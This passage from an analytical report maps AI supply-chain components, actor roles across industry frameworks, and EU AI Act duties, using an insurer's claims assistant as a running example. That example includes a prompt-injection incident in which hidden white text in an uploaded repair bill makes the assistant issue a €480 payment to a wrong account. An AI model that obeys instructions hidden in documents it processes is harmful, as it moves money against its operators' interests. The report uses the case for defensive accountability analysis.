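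The map adds to the disagreement over where components belong by grouping retrieved text, memory and tools as "orchestration" within the model section. Burke and colleagues put documents for retrieval under data, while CoSAI's layers put data connections under the application. The insurer's policy documents could therefore belong to the data, the model or the application, and two of these classifications come from the same organisation. An incident report should name the component as well as the broad category, because the category alone will make it hard to compare with other reports.

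The map's best feature may be its rule about connections. *Adding a Component*, the guide for contributors, requires each new component to have a short, concrete noun as its title and a list of the components that send data to it or receive data from it. Both components' entries must list the connection. If the payment tool's entry shows requests arriving from the model but the model's entry doesn't mention the payment tool, a script rejects the change. The script also looks for components with no connections, which the rules allow only when the isolation is intentional.

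Such a check finds omissions, but it misses a confusing connection if both ends agree on it. In the map, the application's "input handling" receives data from the model and sends it to the application. Yet it is described as a filter against malicious input from users and other outsiders, so one would expect it to send data to the model, as it does in the guide's sample entry. Perhaps one contributor meant input to the application and another meant input to the model, which only a person reading both entries would notice.

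### How detailed the list should be

A long list of components can still lack detail where it matters. *Capabilities*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists 25 things that a generative AI service can do and imports another 14 from a general list for cloud services. Eight of the 25 are single settings, such as the maximum length of a response or temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Six more are ways of writing a prompt. But a single entry for plug-ins covers web search, running code and any other tool, so the claims assistant's tool for moving money would fall under the same entry as a calculator.

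FINOS catalogues the features of a service that a bank might buy, and a buyer can test each setting. The list suits that purpose better than it would suit an investigation. Such a detailed list also takes more work to check. If the insurer checked every component against the nine threat categories of Burke and colleagues, twelve components would give 108 combinations, which a few people could discuss in a day or two. All 39 FINOS entries would give 351, many of them pointless, such as the theft of a temperature setting.

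Some settings do matter. FINOS has an entry for context length, which determines how much earlier text the model uses. If a customer uploads a 90-page repair file and the program drops the oldest text to make room, it could drop the rule about €500. The insurer can record the setting under the component it belongs to instead of giving it its own line.

Software companies already list components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes as a nested inventory. A component can contain others, so readers can stop at "payment tool" or look at the code libraries inside it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a version for AI. Its seven groups of entries, as SecurityWeek lists them, include components such as models, datasets and infrastructure, but also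 performance indicators and security properties, which only describe components. All the groups are optional, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, so two suppliers could both provide an AI bill of materials and leave out different things.

### Three tests for a component

A candidate deserves its own line in the main list if it passes three tests.

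1. *Separate supply.* Somebody could deliver or replace it without replacing the parts around it. Such a part can also arrive already compromised.
2. *An identifiable interface.* There is a known place where data or commands enter or leave it, so somebody can put a check there.
3. *One party can change it.* When it needs fixing, there is one organisation that can do so without waiting for the others.

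A candidate component that fails usually belongs inside a larger component or needs splitting. For example, the "reasoning core" in CoSAI's map is useful for thinking about agents, but in the claims assistant it is the fine-tuned model at work. It isn't listed separately because nobody could buy it separately from the model.

The *system prompt* counts as a component because of how people manage it, though perhaps not as clearly as one would like. The software firm keeps it in a file, can replace it in a minute, and knows exactly where it joins the rest of the text, but the model may not keep it separate from that text. CoSAI separates the system prompt from the instructions that tell an agent how to plan and when to call tools. Here the software firm wrote all of them and can change them together, so one line in the list covers them all. If the firm moved to a rented agent platform with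 its own planning instructions, those would need a second line.

*Text retrieved at run time* is harder to classify. The insurer's index of policy documents passes all three tests, but it only stores the text. The passages the program retrieves from it last for one conversation, and the program combines them with text from customers, repairers and anyone else who can add words to a bill. No single party can change all of this text, but the software firm can change the rules for admitting it and can add filters at both the upload form and the search function. It is sensible to treat the whole incoming channel as one component and record the author of each text in a separate field. The repair bill then has a clear place in the list, even while the parties disagree about whether it was user input or a retrieved document.

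How to list *agent memory* depends on how long it lasts. Notes that disappear at the end of a conversation are run-time text. If the software firm lets the assistant remember customers between claims, the notes need a database, which has a supplier and an interface for reading and writing, and which the firm can wipe. The insurer should list that database separately, because a hidden instruction stored in it could affect next month's claims as well as today's. The assistant in the example has no such memory.

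A *tool connector* is the software that turns a model's request into an action in another system. It clearly counts as a component, but its credentials are harder to classify. The payment tool needs a secret key before the bank will accept its orders. Because the insurer can cancel the key without touching the tool's code, the key is strictly a separate component. Listing the two together is still convenient, because neither can make a payment without the other, and the nested inventory can show the key under the tool. A company with 30 tools and a dedicated team for keys would probably list them separately.

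*Safety filters* don't work as a single category because the term covers controls in different parts of the system. Some of a model's caution comes from training and exists only in its weights, so it can't be swapped for another vendor's product. A filter that scans text on its way to the model is a product that companies sell. A rule that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts is a few lines of code in the payment tool. CoSAI's tables also separate these controls, placing content filtering in the information layer, application safety systems in the application layer and model safety systems in the platform layer. The insurer should record each filter as a control on the component where it operates, so that an investigator can tell which filter failed.

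### The claims assistant in twelve components

Applied to the example, with a few compromises, the tests give the following list.

| Component | In the claims assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The original training text, plus old claims letters for fine-tuning | Model developer for the original text, software firm for the letters |
| Base weights | The general language model | Model developer |
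| Fine-tuned weights | The version adapted to claims | Software firm |
| Model-serving endpoint | The address that accepts text and returns the model's output | Platform company |
| Cloud infrastructure | Computers, storage and networks | Cloud company |
| Model gateway | A checkpoint in front of the endpoint that can filter text and limit use | Platform company |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including the €500 rule | Software firm |
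| Policy-document index | A searchable copy of the insurer's policy wording | Insurer |
| Text retrieved or uploaded at run time | Policy passages, customer messages, photographs, bills | Many authors, but the software firm controls what gets in |
| Payment tool and its credentials | The function that sends money, and the key that the bank accepts | Software firm for the tool, insurer for the key |
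| User accounts and permissions | Logins for customers and staff, and limits on what each may do | Insurer |
| Logs | Records of prompts, outputs and payments | Software firm |

The right-hand column shows who can make a change, but that party is not always accountable for the result. Where the column names two companies, the insurer should keep two nested entries. Logs are more scattered than the table shows because the platform and cloud companies also keep their own, so an investigator who asks only the software firm will get an incomplete record.

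The list has no line for the software firm's ordinary program code. That code belongs in a normal SBOM, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group still expects AI systems to have, since they are software too. An exception is the step that copies words from a bill into the prompt, which is worth recording under run-time text because a filter for invisible characters would go there.

With this list, the parties can retrace the €480 payment. The white sentence entered as run-time text and passed through the model gateway, which had no filter for it. The endpoint then sent it to the fine-tuned weights, and the model's output contained a payment request. The system prompt didn't block the request because it only forbade payments above €500. The payment tool then used its key to send the money to an account that didn't belong to the policyholder. The policy-document index wasn't involved, and neither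 the cloud infrastructure nor the user accounts malfunctioned.

The list needs version numbers to stay useful. Suppose the model developer releases new base weights in March and the software firm fine-tunes them in April. The insurer's website looks the same in May, but two of the twelve components are new, and an earlier test of how the assistant handles hidden instructions no longer applies to the version now paying claims.

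## Defining the actors

The last column of the component list names the companies that supply one insurer. Another insurer would have different suppliers, and a model developer with thousands of customers can't keep a separate list for each. A shared taxonomy therefore assigns each component to a role, such as "whoever trains the model", and each organisation works out which roles it holds.

### Roles and organisations

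A role is a function in building, supplying or using an AI system. One organisation may hold several roles. The software firm, for example, built the claims assistant and trained its fine-tuned weights. Organisations may also share a role, as when the software firm and the model developer each trained a set of weights.

A company's role can differ from one system to the next. The model developer supplies only the model for the insurer's claims assistant, but if it also sells the insurer's staff a chatbot for drafting letters, it supplies that whole application. A company that asks about its role in AI generally, rather than in one system at a time, will get a muddled answer.

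A company's role determines which controls it selects. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes four steps for using the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue. A company identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that fit its role, puts them in place, and checks the result with a questionnaire that now has 320 questions. A company that picks the wrong role at the second step could follow the other steps carefully and still leave its own part of the system unprotected.

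### Three tests for separating roles

Two parties probably need separate roles if the following questions have different answers for each of them.

1. *Who can change the component?* The model developer can retrain the base weights. The cloud company stores the same file on its disks but has no means of improving the model.
2. *Who can see it fail?* The software firm's logs show the hidden text in the repair bill and the payment request that followed. The insurer sees only a payment of €480 on its bank statement, and the model developer sees nothing at all.
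3. *Who has a contract with the party harmed?* The insurer lost the €480, and its contract is with the software firm. If the assistant had leaked a policyholder's medical bills instead, the policyholder's contract would be with the insurer.

Although the platform company and the cloud company both run computers, it makes sense to give them separate roles because they differ in what they can change, what they can see and whom they contract with. The platform company can add a filter to the model gateway, which the cloud company can't. It can also see unusual requests arriving, while the cloud company mostly sees that its machines are busy. The platform company has a contract with the software firm, and the cloud company has one with the platform company. The platform company's gateway team and endpoint team can share a role because they work for the same supplier under the same contract, and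 outsiders have no reason to distinguish them.

The tests sometimes give different results. For example, the insurer can cancel the key to the payment tool, but the software firm is more likely to notice misuse. The first test should usually count most, because a party that can only see a failure has to ask somebody else to end it. The third test identifies whom the injured party will call first, but it doesn't settle legal liability, which can exist without a contract.

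### The five actors in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance defines five actors for its AI Controls Matrix (AICM).

| Actor | What it does | Components it typically controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes base or fine-tuned models | Training data, weights |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms that connect models to business systems and govern their use | Model gateway, serving endpoint |
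| Application provider | Builds products for end users on top of models | System prompt, tools |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or products and governs that use internally | User accounts, permissions |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure underneath | Computers, storage, networks |

Five roles make ten pairs, and about half of those need some explanation.

The model provider decides what goes into the weights, and the orchestrated service provider makes finished weights available to others. Control A&A-01 requires every actor to write an audit policy, but the guidance varies by role. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the policy covers the choice of training data and the model's design, training and testing. An orchestrated service provider's policy covers deployment, scaling and the monitoring of live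 services.

Orchestrated service providers and cloud service providers both sell some form of computing. A cloud provider's machines can also run software unrelated to AI, like payroll systems, whereas an orchestrated service such as a model gateway is useful only with a model.

The orchestrated service provider sells to developers who will build something, while the application provider supplies end users with a product for a particular purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) accordingly extends the audit policy to user interactions and the protection of end users.

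A model provider influences how a model responds to instructions in general, while an application provider chooses the instructions the model receives. This boundary is clear for a system prompt but much less clear for fine-tuning, which changes the weights to suit one application.

The application provider builds the product, and the AI customer decides who may use it and for what. Much of the customer's work is checking other companies' evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) says the customer's audit policy should cover whether its providers' assurances meet its own requirements, and should extend to those providers' own suppliers. In the example, "AI customer" means the insurer. The people who upload repair bills are the insurer's customers, but they have no role in the scheme.

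The other five pairs cause less trouble. Three of them pair the AI customer with a supplier of models, platforms or computers. In the other two, a cloud company rents machines to a model provider or an application provider, and that provider decides what to run on them.

### Two roles, six or eight

Google's *Risks*, a guide to its original risk map, uses a simpler division. A *model creator* trains or develops models for itself or others, and a *model consumer* uses models to build products. Google assigns each risk to the creator, the consumer or both, depending on who is responsible for the controls that reduce it.

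Three of the five companies in the example don't clearly fit either role. The platform company and the cloud company neither trained the model nor built a product for end users with it, and the insurer bought a product that someone else had built. Google expects all parties to apply governance controls to every risk, so the insurer has some work to do but no named role to record it under.

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 has six main roles. Pivot Point Security's *AI Partner, AI Provider and/or AI Producer* (2025), a consultancy's guide to them, describes them roughly as follows:

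- An *AI producer* designs, trains and tests models or other AI components.
- An *AI provider* offers a platform for building AI products, or a product or service that uses AI.
- An *AI partner* contributes without fully controlling the system. Examples include system integrators, data suppliers, evaluators and auditors.
- An *AI customer* uses AI products or services.
- An *AI subject* is a person or other party whom the system affects.
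- A *relevant authority* makes policy or regulates.

This list is the broadest of the four schemes because it includes people and institutions outside the commercial supply chain. But Pivot Point Security counts software companies, cloud hosts and data centre operators as AI providers, so the term would cover three of the insurer's four suppliers. If a contract required "the AI provider" to filter uploads, it would be unclear which of the three was responsible. The standard's sub-roles help somewhat by separating platform providers from providers of products or services.

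The names "producer" and "provider" are also easy to confuse, and a busy procurement department probably will mix them up. When Pivot Point Security explains how the two divide accountability, it makes producers accountable for the quality of models and then makes "producers" accountable for how the system is used, where it presumably meant "providers".

CoSAI has eight roles, which it calls personas. Its model provider and application developer are close to the Alliance's. An AI platform provider supplies computing and platform services, while a separate "AI model serving" persona runs the software that delivers a model's predictions. Agentic platform and framework providers supply the environments in which agents plan and use tools. Data providers supply data for training, evaluation or use at run time. On the buyer's side, AI system users use the product, and AI system governance sets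 the rules for it and checks that people follow them.

Some of these distinctions pass the three tests easily. A data provider, for example, can correct a dataset but usually can't see how the resulting model behaves, and it often has a contract only with the company that trained the model. The distinction between users and governance, however, can fall within a single organisation. At the insurer, claims staff would be users and the compliance department would be governance, but a supplier would deal with both under one contract. Suppliers don't need that distinction, though the insurer may well want it in its internal procedures.

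Model serving and platform provision overlap. CoSAI's examples of platform providers include "model API services", which let other programs send requests to a model, but managing such connections is also the first duty it lists for model serving. It distinguishes model serving from managing physical infrastructure, yet includes securing the "underlying infrastructure" among the duties of model serving. The claims assistant's platform company would hold both personas, so the division would be little help to the software firm in deciding whom to call.

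CoSAI describes the industry using eight roles but assigns work using only five, apparently because it found five more practical for dividing up tasks. The main tables in its appendix have five columns: model provider, cloud or platform provider, agentic provider, application developer, and end user or organisation. Users and governance share a column, model serving has none of its own, and the data provider is absent.

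A short list of roles has an advantage because each boundary between two roles is a place where two companies could disagree about who does what. With *n* roles there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible boundaries, though many will never cause a dispute. Two roles have one boundary, five have ten, six have 15, and eight have 28. A table matching every role to the claims assistant's twelve components would also grow from 24 cells with two roles to 96 with eight.

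A short list of roles can leave disagreements between organisations that share a role. If the platform company and the cloud company are both "the provider", the taxonomy no longer shows the boundary between them, though their contracts still do. A reasonable rule is to add a role only when the three tests separate it from the existing ones and at least one control would then have a different owner. Five roles seem about right for the commercial part of the chain, provided that each describes one recognisable kind of business, but one of the Alliance's five does not.

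### The orchestrated service provider

The short definition of an orchestrated service provider suggests a company like the one that serves the language model to the software firm. The term covers at least three kinds of work in the Cloud Security Alliance's longer guidelines.

Some passages describe the provider as operating a model platform. A&A-01 refers to "AI model deployment infrastructure, scaling mechanisms, API integrations". Under STA-07, the provider runs a gateway and keeps its tenants apart, so customers who share the platform can't reach one another's data.

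In others it manages deployment pipelines, the automated steps that move a new model version from testing into live use. Under SEF-07, on incident response, it should record incidents "affecting deployment pipelines" separately from problems in the model. Under SEF-09, it should keep records of unauthorised "model promotions", where a version is moved into live use.

The third kind of business supplies people to label data, a job called annotation. For example, people may have to label thousands of photographs before a model can learn to distinguish storm damage from flooding. Under the role-specific guidance for STA-01, the provider needs policies for "workforce and subcontractor security management" and access controls for "distributed workforces". STA-03 adds the risk of staff turnover. STA-13 calls for checks on "annotation platforms" and a rehearsal of a data breach "within the labeling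 platform", and it doesn't mention gateways or tenants.

Sometimes the different businesses appear side by side. The first item under STA-02 is about gateways and tenant isolation, and the next is about quality checks on data annotation. STA-05 moves from managing a workforce to dividing computing resources between tenants. STA-06 combines "access controls for annotation/platform systems" with the configuration of communicating software services. STA-04, by contrast, is entirely about platforms.

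Perhaps some contributors took "service" to mean software that runs over the internet, while others took it to mean work people do for a client. Each item makes sense for some company, but the platform company in the example employs no annotators, and a labelling contractor has no model gateway.

In the companion document for auditors, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), none of the questions from STA-01 to STA-13 mentions labelling staff. The questions for STA-01 concern agents, toolchains and plug-ins, those for STA-02 and STA-07 include tenant isolation, and those for STA-13 concern governance across "AI, data, cloud, and orchestration services". A labelling contractor could therefore follow the implementation guidance and train all its annotators in security, but an auditor might still ask how it isolates its plug-ins.

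Two further slips suggest that even the drafters sometimes confused the roles. The document is for auditors of orchestrated service providers, but the first check under SEF-02 is whether "the AP", the application provider, has incident procedures. SEF-10 also refers to the application provider's ability to meet its obligations.

An auditor who knew which business they were visiting would ask quite different things.

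| Kind of firm | A sensible question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model platform | Can one customer read another's prompts or logs? | Gateway settings, tests of tenant isolation |
| Manager of deployment pipelines | Who approved the model version now in use, and can you restore the last one? | Approval records, signature checks, rollback tests |
| Data-labelling contractor | Has everyone who saw the claims photographs had security training and signed a confidentiality agreement? | Training records, access logs, subcontractors' contracts |

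There is still a decent case for a broad role. Companies in the middle of the supply chain tend to sell bundles. A single platform may host models, manage new versions and run agents, so if these were three separate roles, one company would often fill all of them. The products also change faster than standards do, so a narrow definition might be out of date within a year. Customers benefit, too, from having one party that is supposed to see how all the services work together. Under A&A-05, the Cloud Security Alliance expects this provider to coordinate audits across components and vendors, which nobody else in the chain is well placed to do.

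The auditing guidelines also exempt companies from some controls on work they don't do. Under MDS-01, which covers the security of training, an auditor can record "Not Applicable" if the provider has no part in training. Similar exemptions apply to scanning model files and handling model documentation. These exemptions make a broad role workable, but they depend on each control having a clear subject. A platform company can't easily mark STA-13 as not applicable, because the control is a general requirement for internal assessments and only the advice beneath it is about annotators.

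The three tests suggest keeping gateways and deployment pipelines together but moving labelling elsewhere. A company that runs a gateway or a pipeline can usually change and observe the other, and it often sells both under one contract. An annotation contractor changes training data, rarely sees the model in use, and contracts with whoever commissioned the labels. It has more in common with a company that sells datasets than with one that serves models.

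On its *AICM Implementation Guidelines* page, the Cloud Security Alliance asks reviewers to identify places where the advice is "too generic or lacks role-specific clarity". The difficulty here is that the advice is quite specific, but to different businesses.

### Hard cases

The five roles are easiest to apply when each company does one thing. Many don't.

A cloud company often serves a model that another firm trained. CoSAI lists Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI among platforms that offer a choice of models. For such a model, the cloud company is a cloud service provider because it supplies the machines, and an orchestrated service provider because it runs the endpoint. Storing the weights doesn't make it the model provider. If the developer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its system prompt and trains a corrected version, customers remain exposed until the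 cloud company installs it. An incident record should therefore name both companies and give the dates when the corrected version was released and installed.

Other developers sell a finished application as well as the model. CoSAI gives OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of products in which one provider manages everything from the infrastructure to the application. In the Alliance's terms, such a company is a model provider, an orchestrated service provider and an application provider. Distinguishing these roles is useful when something fails, even if the buyer has only one contract. A fault in the application affects that product, while a fault in the weights may also affect every other company that has built on the same model.

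An AI customer can also take on its suppliers' roles. Some developers publish *open weights*, which anyone can download. If the insurer downloads these weights and its own engineers build a claims assistant on rented machines, the insurer becomes the orchestrated service provider and the application provider as well as the AI customer. The publisher is still the model provider for the original weights, but it can't see when the insurer's copy fails, and it can't replace that copy. If the publisher releases a better version, the insurer decides whether to use it.

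CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for built-in safety prompts. This rule is hard to justify for downloaded weights, because a safety prompt is ordinary text that the insurer could easily delete. The developer could more reasonably be held responsible for the caution it trained into the weights, at least until somebody fine-tunes them.

The fine-tuner is harder to classify. The Alliance's definition of a model provider includes fine-tuned models, but it describes a company that "develops, trains, and distributes" them. The software firm fine-tunes a model but doesn't distribute it, so if a provider must do all three, the firm isn't one. Fine-tuning for a company's own product also falls somewhere between two of CoSAI's categories: model providers, which "significantly modify existing models for distribution", and application developers, which make only light changes, such as writing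 prompts or adding retrieval. Google's older definition handles this case better because it allows a model creator to train models for its own use.

Auditors face this problem too. Danny Manimbo of the auditing firm Schellman told Pivot Point Security about a healthcare company that further trains an existing image-processing model for particular hospitals and clinics. Manimbo regards the company as both a provider and a producer in the ISO sense, but he calls this a grey area and leaves the decision to the client because it "quickly becomes a legal conversation".

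The first test is usable for security purposes. Anyone who changes the weights is the model provider for the changed version, whether or not they distribute it. The claims assistant then has two model providers, the model developer for the base weights and the software firm for the fine-tuned ones. If the rule applied only to weights changed "significantly", the companies would have to measure the change before they knew who had to check it. The simpler rule also seems safer, because even a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

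A publisher of tool connectors does not clearly fit any of the five actors. The software firm wrote its own payment tool, but it could have installed a connector that a volunteer had published for free. The volunteer could change the code, perhaps for everyone who accepts updates automatically, but would not see the insurer's payments or have a contract with anyone in the chain. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plug-ins and data connections, which is sensible because the developer chose the connector and can remove it. But the publisher is still a separate party, and the software firm may need to warn it or receive warnings from it.

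A publisher that instead runs the connector as an online service can see incoming requests and switch the service off, so it looks much more like an orchestrated service provider. Both kinds of publisher may offer the same code, so an inventory should record how the connector runs as well as who wrote it.

### Parties that the five actors leave out

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines mention some of the missing parties, usually as another party's supplier. In STA-07, for example, the Alliance tells model providers to assess their data suppliers' security, check the quality of the data, and track where it came from, but data suppliers have no guidelines of their own. In STA-08, it asks application providers to include plug-in providers and payment processors in an inventory of business relationships.

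This is adequate for a large supplier under contract, because the buyer can write the necessary duties into the contract. It works less well for a public dataset or a free connector, whose author has no contract with the buyer. A taxonomy can give that author a role without implying that they have accepted any duties. The insurer would then at least know that a component has an outside author with no obligation to fix it.

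Data suppliers also deserve a full role because they may be able to trace errors that other parties can't. If a labelling contractor discovers that one of its annotators marked 2,000 storm photographs as floods, the contractor may be the only party that can identify those photographs. The software firm would see only that the assistant refused some valid claims, and it might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

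Only the ISO list includes people affected by the system, whom it calls AI subjects. URM Consulting notes that they can include employees and vulnerable people. Pivot Point Security (2025) calls the AI subject and the relevant authority "less typical" roles, but central to meeting stakeholders' needs. CoSAI has no persona for affected people who don't use the system, although its governance persona covers some regulatory compliance work.

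At the insurer, a policyholder who uploads a bill is both a user and an AI subject. A repairer awaiting payment is only a subject, as is a passenger whose medical report appears in somebody else's claim. None of them can change a component, so there is no point in giving them controls to operate. They still belong in the taxonomy because the third test depends on knowing who was harmed. They may also be the first to notice a failure. For example, a policyholder knows that a storm caused the damage even if the assistant decided otherwise, and needs somewhere to report the mistake.

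An insurance regulator has no contract with the policyholder and doesn't change any component itself, but it can order the insurer to change one. A security taxonomy can list the regulator as an authority and leave the definition of its powers to the law.

### Roles in the claims assistant

If we add a data supplier to the Alliance's five actors and treat a fine-tuner as a model provider, the five companies have the following roles.

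| Party | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model provider for the base weights | It trained them and can retrain them |
| Platform company | Orchestrated service provider | It runs the serving endpoint and the gateway |
| Cloud company | Cloud service provider | It supplies the computers, storage and networks |
| Software firm | Application provider, and model provider for the fine-tuned weights | It built the assistant and adapted the model to claims |
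| Insurer | AI customer, and data supplier for the policy documents | It decides how to use the assistant and maintains the policy wording |

The insurer is a customer, but it can also be a supplier, which is easy to overlook. If an out-of-date policy document promises cover for garden sheds, the assistant may pay claims for sheds that the insurer no longer covers. The insurer would then suffer a loss caused by text it supplied.

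For the €480 payment, all three tests point to the software firm, since it could also have changed the step that copied hidden text into the prompt. The insurer should therefore call that firm first, although the other companies may have had their own controls to maintain.

These assignments hold only while the arrangement stays the same. If the software firm replaced the hosted model with open weights on machines it rented directly, the platform company would drop out of the table. The software firm would also become the orchestrated service provider and run the gateway and the endpoint itself. The insurer might notice no difference on its website, so its contract should require the software firm to report such a change.

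## Roles fixed by law and public codes

Legislators have already assigned some roles to the insurer and its suppliers. The EU's AI Act uses different tests from those in an industry framework. A company's role under the Act depends more on whose name is on the product, who supplied it first and what the product is for than on what the company can change. A British code of practice and the European standard based on it divide the parties differently again. A shared taxonomy has to record these roles alongside its own.

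### The roles in the AI Act

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the law's definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or starts using it under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the simplest reading of the example, the software firm is the provider of the claims assistant and the insurer is its deployer.

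Two more roles depend on geography and on a company's place in the sales chain. An *importer* is a person or company in the EU that first puts a system on the EU market under the name of someone outside the EU. A *distributor* is anyone else in the chain who makes a system available in the EU. If the software firm were Canadian and sold the assistant through a reseller in Dublin, the reseller would be the importer, and a dealer who bought from the reseller would be a distributor. The law firm Freshfields calls the distributor a catch-all role and notes that neither role applies to general-purpose models.

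A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Such models have their own kind of provider, which in the example is the model developer. The developer has duties towards the software firm, even though it has never seen the claims assistant.

The Act's list of operators also includes product manufacturers and the authorised representatives who act in the EU for providers based elsewhere. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that users and affected persons appear in the Act but do not count as actors under it. The platform company and the cloud company don't clearly fit any of the six roles either, since neither supplies an AI system.

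A company's role can depend more on whose name is on the product than on who did the work. If the insurer commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own brand, it is a provider as well as a deployer, because it has "had a system developed" and put it into service under its own name. If it bought a standard product that carries the software firm's name, it is only a deployer. The code and the insurer's ability to fix it could be the same in both cases.

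### How a customer becomes a provider

The Act's strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment, and pricing life and health insurance. Paying household claims is not on that list, so the claims assistant is probably not high-risk.

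That could change without anyone touching the code. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

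Suppose the insurer notices that the assistant reads medical bills well and starts using it to set health insurance premiums. The insurer then replaces the software firm as the provider of what is now a high-risk system. But the software firm still writes the system prompt and maintains the code, so the insurer has the provider's legal duties and can't carry out most of the repairs.

The law addresses this by requiring the original provider to help. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. If the software firm knew that hidden text in a bill could trigger a payment, it would therefore have to tell the insurer. But the firm does not have to provide any of this help if it clearly specified that its product was not to be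 turned into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the terms of sale could leave the insurer with the duties but no right under this article to the information it needs.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The platform company is not one of the six operators, but it could be such a supplier. The rule does not apply to people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The volunteer who writes a free payment connector would therefore need no such agreement with the insurer, but a company that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model would.

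### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the Act's main cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems. These systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

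Article 15 describes the system but doesn't specify who must secure it. Article 16 makes the provider responsible, which in the health premiums example is the insurer.

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and the white sentence probably counts as an input designed to make the model err. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply. It fits a repairer who hides a payment order in a bill, but a policyholder who does the same has a login and permission to upload documents. A court could reasonably hold that permission to upload a bill isn't permission to order a payment, though the text is open to other readings. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify several legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the matching rules for general-purpose models.

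The matching rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, require providers to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. But a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still supply a model that follows instructions hidden in a repair bill.

### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Articles 15 and 25 are in those sections. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

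| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model for regulators and for firms that build on it | Provider of the model | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | Provider of the system | Since 2 August 2026 |
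| Meet Article 15 and follow Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and, under Article 25, their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III, or 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

The first two rows have exceptions. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

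The Act's definitions have applied since February 2025, according to a timeline from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The software firm and the insurer therefore already have legal names for their roles, but most of the duties attached to those roles do not apply yet. Today the model developer must give the software firm documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and the software firm must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. Nothing in the Act currently requires anyone to filter the repair bill. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may require more, and they define their own roles.

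### Who provides a modified model

The Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a change as likely to meet this test if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

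For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that modifies the model using 2 × 10²⁴ operations (20% of the original) stays below the threshold, but one that uses 4 × 10²⁴ (40%) exceeds it and becomes a provider.

The software firm would fall far below that line. Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights, and the firm fine-tunes it on 50,000 claims letters of 500 tokens (pieces of words) each, or 25 million tokens in total. A common estimate is six operations per weight for every token, so the fine-tuning would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10⁷ = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The firm would have to do more than 200,000 times as much training to cross the line.

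If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the line is a third of a fixed threshold. For original models with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the line is again about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³, so the line is about 3.3 × 10²².

This fallback can be much stricter. Suppose a company uses 10²³ operations to modify a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the company knows the training figure, its threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, thirty times what it used. If it doesn't, it has used about three times the fallback threshold and has to treat itself as a provider, so it has good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

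Anyone who becomes a provider in this way has to document only the modification and the data used for it, not the whole model. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the new provider takes on the duties for such models.

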